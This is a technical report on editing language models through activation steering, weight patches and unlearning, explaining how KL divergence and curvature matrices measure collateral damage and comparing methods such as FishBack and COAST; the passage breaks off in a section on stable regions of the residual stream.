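# Keeping Model Edits Close to the Original Computation

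## What an edit is and what staying close means

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers often want to change one thing about a finished model, for example to correct an outdated fact or make it flatter its users less. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues point out in *CrispEdit* (2026) that retraining from scratch is the cleanest way to do this but also the slowest and most expensive, so developers edit the existing model instead.

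In this report, an edit is a deliberate change to a trained model's internal activations or weights, meant to alter one behaviour or piece of knowledge. Because the same weights serve many abilities, an edit aimed at one can disturb others, which is called collateral damage. The damage can range from a slight loss of accuracy to a collapse into repetitive nonsense, and it can be silent, meaning that the checks used to approve the edit do not detect it. The usual defence is a near-identity edit, which leaves the model computing almost the same thing as before except where a change is intended. "Almost the same" can mean several things, and it matters a great deal which meaning a method enforces.

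### From text to a next-token distribution

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In every layer two components compute something from the vectors and add the result back on. Attention brings in information from other token positions. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simplified formula for one layer:

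$$h_{\text{out}} = h_{\text{in}} + a + m$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the vector that enters the layer at one token position, $a$ is what attention adds to it, $m$ is what the MLP adds, and $h_{\text{out}}$ goes on to the next layer. Real layers also rescale the vector before using it, which the formula leaves out.

This running vector is the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. They note that whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. If an edit adds a vector at layer 13 of a 32-layer model, that vector is part of the input to every later layer, including those unrelated to the behaviour being edited.

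After the last layer, one more matrix (the unembedding) turns the stream into a score $z_i$ for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which make up the next-token distribution. To write a whole answer, the model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs again.

### Three kinds of edit

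Activation steering changes the residual stream while the model runs and leaves the weights alone:

$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha v$$

The vector $h$ is the activation at some layer, $v$ is a fixed steering vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign. Contrastive Activation Addition, a common method for computing $v$, records activations for pairs of answers, one showing a behaviour and one showing its opposite, and averages the differences. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) applied this method to seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The typical length of the activations varies with depth and between models, so the same $\alpha$ can make a relatively large edit in one place and a small one in another. Raj therefore reports a relative edit size, the length of $\alpha v$ divided by the typical length of $h$ at that layer. For example,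 adding a vector of length 2 to activations of typical length 10 gives a relative edit size of 0.2.

A weight patch changes one or more of the model's matrices, often to alter a stored fact:

$$W \;\to\; W + \Delta$$

The layer used to compute $Wh$ and now computes $Wh + \Delta h$. So a patch also adds a vector, but one that depends on the input. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes both kinds of edit as $(W + m_1 \Delta W)h + (b + m_2 \Delta b)$, where $b$ is a constant vector that the layer adds even without an edit. Steering changes only $b$, while a patch can also change $W$.

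An unlearning update trains the model to lose something:

$$\theta_0 \;\to\; \theta$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. Training needs a forget set, the data whose influence should go, and a retain set, the data on which the model should stay as it was. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) gives the general form, which most methods share:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_f) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_r)$$

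Like a patch, $\theta - \theta_0$ is a change to the weights, but training determines it, usually across many matrices at once. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) treats a model retrained from scratch without the forget set as the ideal result of such an update. That model isn't available for comparison, so the original model serves as the reference instead, but only on the retain set.

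### Small everywhere, or zero outside the target

The identity is the map that returns its input unchanged. Any edit to an activation can take the form

$$T(h) = h + \delta(h)$$

with $\delta(h)$ as the departure from the identity. One way to be close is to keep $\delta(h)$ small for every input: $\|\delta(h)\| \le \varepsilon$ for all $h$. Another is to keep $\delta(h)$ near zero on inputs outside the target and let it be as large as it needs to be on the target itself.

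Plain steering adds the same vector, $\delta(h) = \alpha v$, for every input, so it can stay close to the original computation only by being small everywhere, unless someone adds a rule that switches it off. A weight patch can be selective without such a rule. For example, the matrix $\Delta = u k^\top$ adds $u$ multiplied by the dot product of $k$ and $h$. With $k = (1, 0)$ and $u = (0, 5)$, the input $(2, 0)$ receives a push of $(0, 10)$, five times its own length. This patch is far too large to count as small everywhere, but it has no effect on any input at right angles to $k$, such as $(0, 3)$.

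### Close in weights, activations or outputs

Distance in weights, $\|\theta - \theta_0\|$, is the easiest distance to measure because it needs no data, but it is a questionable guide to what a model does. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behaviour. Two models can thus be far apart in weights and identical in function. The same rotation moves every activation, so raw distance between activations has the same problem. A tiny weight change can also shift predictions a lot if it lies along a sensitive direction; the curvature matrix measures this sensitivity.

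Distance in outputs avoids the problem. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, "yes" and "no". The original model gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the edited model gives 0.6 and 0.4. Then

$$\mathrm{KL} = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226 \text{ nats,}$$

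the nat being the unit that comes with natural logarithms. If the two models agree exactly, the result is zero, and it is never negative. It isn't symmetric, however. With the edited model in first place the same pair gives 0.311. Methods differ on the order: *CALIBURN* (2026) presents a widely used retain term with the edited model first, while other work puts the original first, which gives most weight to tokens that the original model considered likely. Divergence also accumulates over an answer. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 2 nats over 200 tokens.

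*TMS* (2026) proves that, for any test that scores answers between 0 and 1, an edit cannot change the expected score by more than the average of $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ over the test's prompts. To rule out a change of even one percentage point, the KL divergence over a whole answer would have to stay below 0.00005 nats. The bound also covers only the prompts on which someone has measured the divergence.

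Most of the evidence on whether KL also predicts damage in practice comes from ordinary fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained small networks to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much worse they became at an unrelated task, classifying pictures of clothes. KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variance in this decline, compared with 52 to 55% for activation distances and 34 to 58% for weight distances. In their language-model runs, KL explained 71%.

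That result has not held consistently in other settings. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate link between KL and forgetting on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six runs for each combination of model and task. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) studied an image model and found that a similarity score for internal representations ranked 48 training runs by retained accuracy almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.96). The score depends on inner products between activations, which don't change under rotation, and this may be part of why it did better than the raw distances in *RL's Razor*. Xia also found that weight distance can be misleading. Training only the last block of the network moved the weights further than a gentler training of the whole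 network, yet it preserved 83.8% of the original accuracy on an outside test, compared with 22.3% for the gentler training. The goal is therefore closeness in outputs on the inputs one cares about. The other measures take less compute and are sometimes good substitutes.

### Four ways to enforce closeness

A soft penalty adds the distance to the training loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D(\theta, \theta_0)$$

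The retain term in unlearning plays this role, and it takes several forms. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) distinguishes ordinary training on the retained answers, a KL term that keeps the model's predictions on retained inputs close to those of a frozen copy, and a term that keeps its internal representations close to the copy's. Ordinary training maintains only the probability of the retained text, while the KL term preserves the whole distribution, including the original model's mistakes. Whatever $D$ is, $\lambda$ sets how much damage is acceptable for a given gain on the edit, so a large enough gain can outweigh any amount of damage.

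A hard limit takes that option away:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\theta, \theta_0) \le \varepsilon$$

Enforcing a limit on the change can be simple for steering. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) tries a fixed list of strengths and keeps the largest one that holds the KL divergence from the unsteered prediction under a threshold. Training requires a more complex method. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) sets a ceiling $\varepsilon$ on the retain loss $\ell_r$ and adjusts the loss's multiplier by $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\, \lambda + \eta(\ell_r - \varepsilon))$, where $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the loss is above the ceiling and falls once it is below. *SAUL* (2026) instead puts the constraint on forgetting, so the push to forget can fall to zero once the model has forgotten enough.

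Projection removes the harmful part of an edit outright. If the columns of a matrix $K$ are the inputs that need protection, and $P$ is a projection with $PK = 0$, then $(W + \Delta P)K = WK$, so the patched layer gives the same output as before on every protected input. This method, called null-space projection, doesn't limit the size of the remaining edit. Ikram and colleagues use a looser version that removes only the directions to which the model's performance on a reference dataset is most sensitive. They do this partly to save computation, because the reference data usually far outnumber the edits. A penalty would require going back to all that data throughout training, whereas they can compute the sensitive directions once and reuse them.

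Early stopping is the crudest of the four methods. Training starts at $\theta_0$ and moves in small steps, so a short run ends near it. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) supports early stopping with a model of training in which one source of error can only grow with each pass through the data. But limiting the number of steps controls output distance only indirectly. Timing can matter too. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies models that pick up an unwanted trait from seemingly unrelated training data. It compares several schedules for a KL penalty, with early stopping as a baseline. Applying the penalty only during the first pass gave a better trade-off than keeping it constant, while schedules that weighted the penalty toward later training did worse than the constant one.

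### Where trust regions come from

Much of this vocabulary comes from numerical optimisation. To minimise a complicated function, an algorithm can build a simple approximation around its current point and minimise that instead. The approximation is accurate only near that point, so the algorithm uses it only within some radius, called the trust region. After each step it compares the actual improvement with the predicted one, then widens the region if the two agree and shrinks it if they don't. Yuan (2015), in *Recent advances in trust region algorithms*, traces the idea to Levenberg, who added a damping term to a least-squares method to prevent overlong steps, and credits a survey by Moré with standardising the name.

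Levenberg's damping is a soft penalty on step length. In the survey *A review of trust region algorithms for optimization*, Yuan notes that the damped step also solves a problem with a hard limit on length. In this problem, the penalty and the limit therefore describe the same step, and they differ only in whether a person chooses the penalty's weight or the maximum length.

Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the idea because their training signal has the same weakness. The algorithm estimates how good a new policy (for a language model, a new next-token distribution) would be from samples produced by the old one, and the estimate gets worse as the two diverge. Trust Region Policy Optimization (2015) caps the divergence between them. Its successor, Proximal Policy Optimization (2017), needs less computation and uses only the ratio of new to old probability for the sampled token. *Rethinking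 the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this ratio can be badly misleading. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, far outside the usual band of 0.8 to 1.2. If it falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which is within the band. In a two-token vocabulary, the KL divergences are about 0.009 and 0.18 nats, so the change within the band is about twenty times larger.

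The borrowed term has a slightly different meaning in model editing. In optimisation and in these policy updates, the region moves with the current point, and nothing limits the total distance travelled. In editing, the region normally stays centred on the original model.

### Why the two aims conflict

Leaving the model alone satisfies every one of these constraints perfectly. The identity has zero distance, does zero damage and has zero effect.

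A small edit can shift a model toward a target concept with relatively little divergence from the original. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of several kinds of edit and found that the model's general competence peaked at about zero strength, while its tendency toward the target concept at first grew roughly in proportion to strength. KL divergence from the original model has its minimum at strength $\alpha = 0$, so for small $\alpha$ it is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}c\alpha^2$ for some constant $c$. If the effect is $a\alpha$ and the KL divergence can be at most $\varepsilon$, the strongest permitted edit has $\alpha = \sqrt{2\varepsilon/c}$ and an effect of $a\sqrt{2\varepsilon/c}$. Doubling the effect therefore requires allowing four times the divergence. These approximations don't hold for large edits.

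In Raj's experiments, a strict budget often resulted in no edit. For each of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect among those that kept the loss on three protected benchmarks within a set budget. Zero strength was always an option. With a budget of one percentage point, the chosen strength was zero for 32 of the 56 combinations. With three points it was zero for only one, and with five points for none. Some of those zeros may be due to noise, since the selection rule relies on cautious confidence bounds and Raj warns that the one-point budget is sensitive to sampling error.

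An edit can in principle be large on its target and zero everywhere else, but this is difficult in practice because unrelated inputs can share components with the target. In the patch with $k = (1, 0)$, for example, the unrelated input $(2, 3)$ receives the full push of $(0, 10)$ because of this overlap.

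## Why equal-sized edits do unequal damage

Relative edit size doesn't measure the direction of the added vector, which strongly affects how much damage the edit does. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models toward about 50 behaviours each and had a separate model rate the answers from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours. Between 33 and 50% of the pairs of steered and rated behaviours they tested showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random steering directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, nudged activations along many single directions and measured the resulting KL divergence. The most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as responsive as the least.

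For small edits, one matrix accounts for these differences in KL divergence.

### The cost of a small step

Let $h$ be an activation at some layer and $\lambda$ the last layer's output vector. Adding a small vector $\delta$ to $h$ changes $\lambda$, which in turn changes the prediction. Each of these two steps has its own matrix.

The Jacobian $J$ of the layers between $h$ and $\lambda$ gives the rate at which each coordinate of $\lambda$ changes with each coordinate of $h$. Adding a small $\delta$ to $h$ therefore changes $\lambda$ by about $J\delta$.

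The softmax Fisher matrix $H$ describes the step from $\lambda$ to probabilities. Each token's score is the dot product of $\lambda$ with that token's row $w_i$ in the unembedding matrix. $H$ is the covariance of the rows, each weighted by the probability $p_i$ of its token:

$$H = \sum_i p_i (w_i - \bar w)(w_i - \bar w)^\top, \qquad \bar w = \sum_i p_i w_i$$

Moving $\lambda$ changes the output distribution a lot if it raises the scores of some likely tokens relative to other likely tokens. If every token's score goes up by the same amount, the softmax cancels the change and the output distribution stays the same.

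The cost formula follows from the definition of KL divergence. The log-probability of a token is $\ln p_i = w_i^\top \lambda - A(\lambda)$, where $A(\lambda) = \ln \sum_j e^{w_j^\top \lambda}$. If $\lambda$ moves by $\Delta$, the divergence of the new prediction from the old one is

$$\mathrm{KL} = A(\lambda + \Delta) - A(\lambda) - \bar w^\top \Delta$$

The first derivative of $A$ is $\bar w$ and its second derivative is $H$. Expanding $A(\lambda + \Delta)$ therefore gives $A(\lambda) + \bar w^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta$ plus smaller terms, and everything up to the quadratic term cancels. Putting $J\delta$ in place of $\Delta$ leaves

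$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^\top H J$$

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this result and identifies $G$ as the Gauss-Newton matrix from numerical optimisation, taken with respect to activations. $G$ is the curvature matrix for activation edits, and the corresponding matrix for weight edits uses derivatives with respect to the weights.

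We can check the formula on the two-token model from the previous section, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1. With two tokens, only the difference between their scores matters, and $H$ reduces to the single number $p(1-p) = 0.09$. Lowering the probability of "yes" to 0.89 takes a shift of 0.106 in that difference. The formula gives 0.00051 nats for this shift, and the exact value is 0.00052. Lowering the probability to 0.6 takes a shift of 1.79, for which the formula gives 0.144 nats and the exact value is 0.226. The formula is therefore accurate for small edits but can be far off for large ones.

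$p(1-p)$ also depends on how sure the model is. It is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and 0.09 when $p = 0.9$, so the same small shift in scores does almost three times as much damage at even odds. $G$ therefore changes from input to input, and from one token of an answer to the next. A steering vector may have almost no effect where the next word is obvious but a large one where several words are plausible.

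Within a single input, the differences between directions can be much larger. Suppose activations have two coordinates and

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A step of 0.1 along the first axis does $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 \times 0.1^2 = 0.5$ nats of damage, while a step of the same length along the second axis does 0.005 nats.

Real models are far more lopsided than this, and pushing an activation in most directions hardly affects the next token. Wang and colleagues computed $G$ exactly for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model whose activations have 768 coordinates. The eigenvalues of $G$ measure the damage done by edits along the matrix's own axes, and were 100 and 1 in the example. In GPT-2 Small, the largest was between about 50 million and 95 million times the smallest. They also computed an effective rank, which would be 768 if edits in every direction did equal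 damage and 1 if only one direction did any. Its median was 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, it was between 3 and 6, although there they could examine only the 50 or so strongest directions.

### The cheapest way to make a given change

An edit that does little damage is useful only if it also changes the target concept. Let $q$ be the vector for which $q^\top\delta$ gives the change in that concept, to first order, and suppose the edit must achieve $q^\top\delta = \rho$. The problem is then to find the $\delta$ that meets this constraint with the least damage.

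At the minimum, no adjustment that keeps $q^\top\delta$ fixed can lower the cost any further. That happens only when $G\delta$ is a multiple of $q$, and choosing the multiple to satisfy the requirement gives the closed form in *FishBack*:

$$\delta^\star = \frac{\rho}{q^\top G^\dagger q}\; G^\dagger q$$

$G^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts $G$ on the directions in which edits do damage and maps the rest to zero. If $G$ is the identity matrix, equal-sized edits do equal damage in every direction, and the solution reduces to the Euclidean step, a step along $q$.

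In the example, let $q = (1, 1)$ and $\rho = 0.1$. The Euclidean step is $(0.05, 0.05)$ and does $\tfrac{1}{2}(100 \times 0.0025 + 0.0025) \approx 0.126$ nats of damage. The best step is about $(0.001, 0.099)$ and does about 0.005 nats, roughly 25 times less. It is also 40% longer than the Euclidean step, so a limit on length alone could rule out the safer edit and allow the more damaging one.

The reduction in damage depends on $q$. With $q = (1, 0)$, the concept responds only to the axis where edits do more damage, so both methods take the same step and there is no reduction. Wang and colleagues show that the damage can fall by at most a factor of $(1+\kappa)^2/4\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue. For $\kappa = 100$ this limit is 25.5, and the example reaches it because $q$ is split evenly between the two axes.

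Steering by output distance started at the last layer, where no Jacobian is involved. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, begin with a linear probe, a vector whose dot product with $\lambda$ indicates how strongly the concept is present. The usual method adds the probe to $\lambda$, but theirs adds it to $\bar w$, the average unembedding row under the current prediction, and then finds the $\lambda$ that produces the new average. They prove that, for a given probe reading, this minimizes the KL divergence from the original prediction, even for large changes. In one example, Gemma-3-4B is about to write a verb such as "maintain", and the aim is to get "maintains" instead. Plain addition gave a lot of probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way, while their method moved probability directly from one verb form to the other.

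Most steering happens many layers earlier. FishBack uses the Jacobian to carry both the probe $\beta$ and the measure of damage back to the steered layer, where the probe becomes $q = J^\top\beta$. Wang and colleagues also tried using $H$ at earlier layers without the Jacobian. On the two larger models, the resulting direction at early and middle layers was almost parallel to $q$ (cosine about 0.95), so it corrected very little.

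### How FishBack performed

The formula needs adjusting before it works on a real model. Because $G$ is nearly singular, Wang and colleagues add a small constant to its diagonal. The solution may also be so close to perpendicular to $q$ that reaching the target would take an enormous step. They therefore fix the component along $q$ at 0.3 of the step's length for GPT-2 Small and 0.5 for the larger models, and use the formula only for the remainder. They then make the edit in up to 30 small steps. The method they tested is therefore a blend of the Euclidean step and the theoretical optimum.

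The tests covered three verb changes: *run* to *runs*, *running* and *ran*. Each method had to bring the new form's share of the two forms' combined probability to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The comparison includes only cases in which both methods reached the target, so it compares their side effects at the same intended effect. The side effect is the off-target KL, which is the divergence over all tokens except the verb forms, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1.

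The table gives the median ratio of each alternative's off-target KL to FishBack's. It covers four layers of GPT-2 Small and the early and middle layers of the two larger models. A value of 2 means the alternative caused twice FishBack's divergence.

| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd (difference from a single pair of prompts) | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
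| ITI (directions from probes on attention heads) | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| ReFT (a small trained intervention) | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery (a fitted affine map) | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| Best of these five, chosen afterwards for each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| FishBack with $G$ replaced by the identity | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

The medians all favour FishBack, but individual cases vary widely. On GPT-2 Small, Contrastive Activation Addition did less damage than FishBack in nearly a third of cases. The five established methods also differ from FishBack in more than how they account for damage, since they add a direction fixed in advance while FishBack recomputes its direction as it goes. The bottom row isolates the contribution of $G$, which is a modest 23% reduction on GPT-2 Small. The theoretical maximum reduction for that model is a factor of more than ten million, but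 it applies to the undamped formula and the least favourable $q$, so it is a poor guide to ordinary concepts.

The 2.45 for Qwen3-8B needs some care because the comparison leaves out the failures. With $G$ replaced by the identity, the method reached only 23 to 36% of the targets on that model, compared with 68 to 75% for FishBack. ActAdd has a similar problem on GPT-2 Small, where it reached one target in eight at layer 3.

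The off-target measure also has a gap. Wang and colleagues accepted a context only if the model's three most likely next tokens were all verb forms from their list and together held at least 70% of the probability. The measure excludes those tokens, so it covers at most 30% of the original prediction, and a switch from "maintain" to "operates" would not count as a side effect. Their appendix calls the tokens outside the list the dominant part of the non-target change because verb forms hold little of the probability in these contexts, but that reason is hard to reconcile with the selection rule.

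About three quarters of the way through the larger models, the advantage mostly disappeared. After correction for multiple testing, only one of 18 comparisons remained significant at layer 24 of Llama-3-8B, and two of 18 at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B. This seems to be partly because $G$ is less lopsided there. The ratio of its largest to smallest eigenvalue fell between the early and late layers by a factor of 3 on Llama-3-8B and 40 on Qwen3-8B. On GPT-2 Small, the ratio is still near 50 million at layer 11, and all 18 comparisons there were significant.

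The amount of computation is a more practical obstacle. Ordinary steering just adds a stored vector. FishBack on an 8-billion-parameter model needs the equivalent of roughly 280 partial runs of the network to find the important directions of $G$, then about two more for each of the 30 steps. This produces only one next-token prediction, so a 200-token answer would take 200 times as much computation unless the same direction could be used for many tokens.

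As Wang and colleagues argue, their theorem holds for any $q$, so testing more concepts could not change it. But the theorem doesn't determine how large the method's benefit is, which is what would justify the extra effort. Verb endings are also an unusually simple target, because the whole change appears in the next token. Sycophancy, by contrast, develops over a whole answer and has no list of token pairs. No one has yet tested whether a method that minimises next-token divergence would reduce the side effects of steering such a trait.

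### Using ordinary activations as the guide

A much cheaper approach judges sensitivity from the activations themselves. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, assume that the things a model represents correspond to directions $f$ in activation space. If steering moves an activation from $h$ to $x$, the amount of feature $f$ changes by $f^\top(x - h)$. Squaring this and averaging over all the features other than the target gives

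$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f^\top (x-h))^2\big] = (x-h)^\top \Sigma\,(x-h), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[f f^\top]$$

Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues run ordinary text through the model and use the second moment of its activations, $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[h h^\top]$. The resulting measure has the same form as the KL formula, with $\Sigma$ in place of $G$. For example, if the ordinary activations were $(3, 0)$ half the time and $(0, 1)$ the other half, $\Sigma$ would have 4.5 and 0.5 on its diagonal. Moving along the first axis would then count nine times as much as moving the same distance along the second.

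The steering method COAST looks for the vector $x$ that minimizes the objective while keeping the activation's original length and having a required cosine with the steering direction. If $\Sigma$ treats all directions alike, the solution is a plain rotation of the activation toward the steering direction. Otherwise there is no one-step solution, so COAST starts from the rotated vector and improves it by gradient descent. Generation with COAST was 0.9 to 4.0% slower than without steering.

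Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the weighted change tracks real damage by steering Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct at various strengths with ActAdd and COAST. They plotted the change against accuracy on six benchmarks of 100 questions each, and the correlation was stronger than −0.9 on every one. This doesn't show that weighting by $\Sigma$ improved the correlation. Stronger steering both increases the change and lowers accuracy, so the plain squared length of the step might have correlated almost as well.

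Comparing COAST with plain rotation tests the weighting more directly, and the results are mixed. Averaged over steering strengths and benchmarks, COAST's accuracy was 0.33 points higher on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.29 higher on Gemma-2-9B, but 0.25 lower on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.02 lower on Qwen2.5-14B. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, was the only benchmark where COAST did better on all four models, by 0.3 to 2.3 points. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that overly large optimisation steps explain the cases where rotation did better.

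FishBack and COAST thus solve nearly the same problem with different matrices. $G$ comes from the model's outputs and is specific to one input. $\Sigma$ comes from activation statistics and is the same for every input, so it needs computing only once. The methods give different results when how much activations vary along a direction doesn't match how much that direction affects the output. COAST protects a high-variation direction even if it has no effect on later layers, and it treats edits along a low-variation direction as minor even if the output is very sensitive to them. Neither group tested its method against the other's, so whether $\Sigma$ is a good substitute for $G$ depends on how often the directions in which activations normally vary are also the ones to which the output is sensitive. Some evidence on this comes from research on a different subject.

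### The puzzle of sparse-autoencoder errors

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, in the hope that each vector stands for something recognisable. This reconstruction always differs a little from the original. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, replaced activations in GPT-2 Small with their reconstructions, and then with random points at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the reconstructions shifted the next-token distribution about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence, which suggests that the autoencoders' errors lie in directions to which the model is more sensitive.

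A commenter on Gurnee's post suggested early on that the autoencoder might have found the right directions but the wrong amount of each. Its errors would then lie along directions the model uses, while a random error would mostly lie along other directions.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, showed that much of the effect came from the choice of random errors. Gurnee had drawn them evenly from all directions, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim generated random activations with the same covariance as real ones and used the difference between two of them as the error. These errors moved the output about as much as the autoencoder's errors did, with a near-equal effect at layer 6 and a looser match at other layers. Using the difference between two real activations gave almost the same result.

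This supports the assumption behind COAST fairly well. In GPT-2 Small at least, the directions in which activations ordinarily vary are, on average, the ones the output responds to. However, Lee and Heimersheim note that the pattern was less clear in individual curves.

Even so, the errors aren't random. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict each error vector from the original activation with a linear map. Depending on the autoencoder, the map explained 15% to 72% of the variance, which suggests that the autoencoders largely fail to learn whole groups of directions. Engels and colleagues then inserted the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error into the model separately. Each raised the loss roughly in proportion to how large it was, so neither was especially harmful for its size.

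An error can even improve the model's predictions. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), the model predicts the next token better from the autoencoder's reconstructions than from the original activations. Most of what the autoencoder discards is perpendicular to the direction that matters for the current prediction, and restoring that perpendicular part raised the loss by 0.33. The perpendicular part presumably has other uses in the model that a test on the current prediction would not detect.

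In most layers of GPT-2 Small, the activation of a text's first token is more than ten times as long as the others. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that autoencoders reconstruct this activation with a smaller relative error than later ones, but that replacing it with the reconstruction damages the model's predictions more. The proposed reason is that later tokens rely on the first token's activation through attention, even though the prediction at the first position does not. FishBack accounts only for the prediction at the position it edits, so it would miss this kind of damage.

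Recent work has also found that reconstruction error is a poor predictor of behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six autoencoders at the same point in Gemma-3 1B, on three tasks including copying and subject-verb agreement. It measures how often the separate effects of dictionary vectors predict the wrong sign for their combined effect on the output. The rank correlation between these mistakes and reconstruction error was between −0.11 and −0.01.

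### What a quadratic cost leaves out

With a fixed $G$, the damage from an edit along a mixture of directions follows a quadratic formula. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether models behave this way. They took pairs of directions for concepts such as wealth and gender, and measured how far they had to push an activation along each direction, or along a mixture of the two, before the output changed by a set amount. Their formula for the response adds the components along the two directions, each raised to a power $p$, where $p = 2$ is the quadratic case. Random directions gave values of $p$ very close to 2, but the median for concept directions was 2.3, which means the model is more sensitive to pure concepts than to mixtures of them.

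With $p = 2.3$, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to go only about 5% further than a pure direction to have the same effect. If the same rule held for a mixture of 100 directions, it would have to go about 35% further. In that case, a quadratic formula fitted to generic directions could understate the effect of a steering vector that lines up with a single concept. The result held for six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

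A single measure of damage also doesn't show which behaviours will change. Ong and colleagues found that steering, whatever its aim, tends to make answers either longer and more explanatory or shorter and blunter, and that this pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in the side effects they measured. The similarity between two steering vectors poorly predicted whether steering with one would affect the behaviour the other targets. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance, and the best of several variants, including some that adjust for activation statistics, explained at most 23%. Part of the reason is that similarity is symmetric while side effects are not. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

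Ong and colleagues had more success when they took the later layers into account. They used unsteered text to learn how a change at the steering layer affects a layer four or five further on, where they applied a linear probe for each behaviour. For the side effects their method flagged as large, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78% of cases.

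## Why damage can appear suddenly

The quadratic damage formula describes how a model responds very close to the original activation. It can badly underestimate the damage from larger edits if the response is flat there and steep further out, as it often is in real models. Suppose a model is choosing between "yes" and "no", and "yes" starts 3 points ahead. As the edit's strength $s$ grows from 0 to 1, the lead follows $3 - 6/(1 + e^{-20(s - 0.5)})$, so it stays near 3 at first, drops steeply around $s = 0.5$ and ends near −3. At full strength, the formula predicts less than a millionth of a nat of damage, but the true figure is 2.7 nats.

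### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied two OLMo and three Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They ran a model on two prompts and recorded the activations $A$ and $B$ at the last token after the first layer. Then they ran the first prompt again with $A$ replaced by a mixture of the two, for 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and measured how far the output of the last layer moved:

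$$d(\alpha) = \|F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A))\|$$

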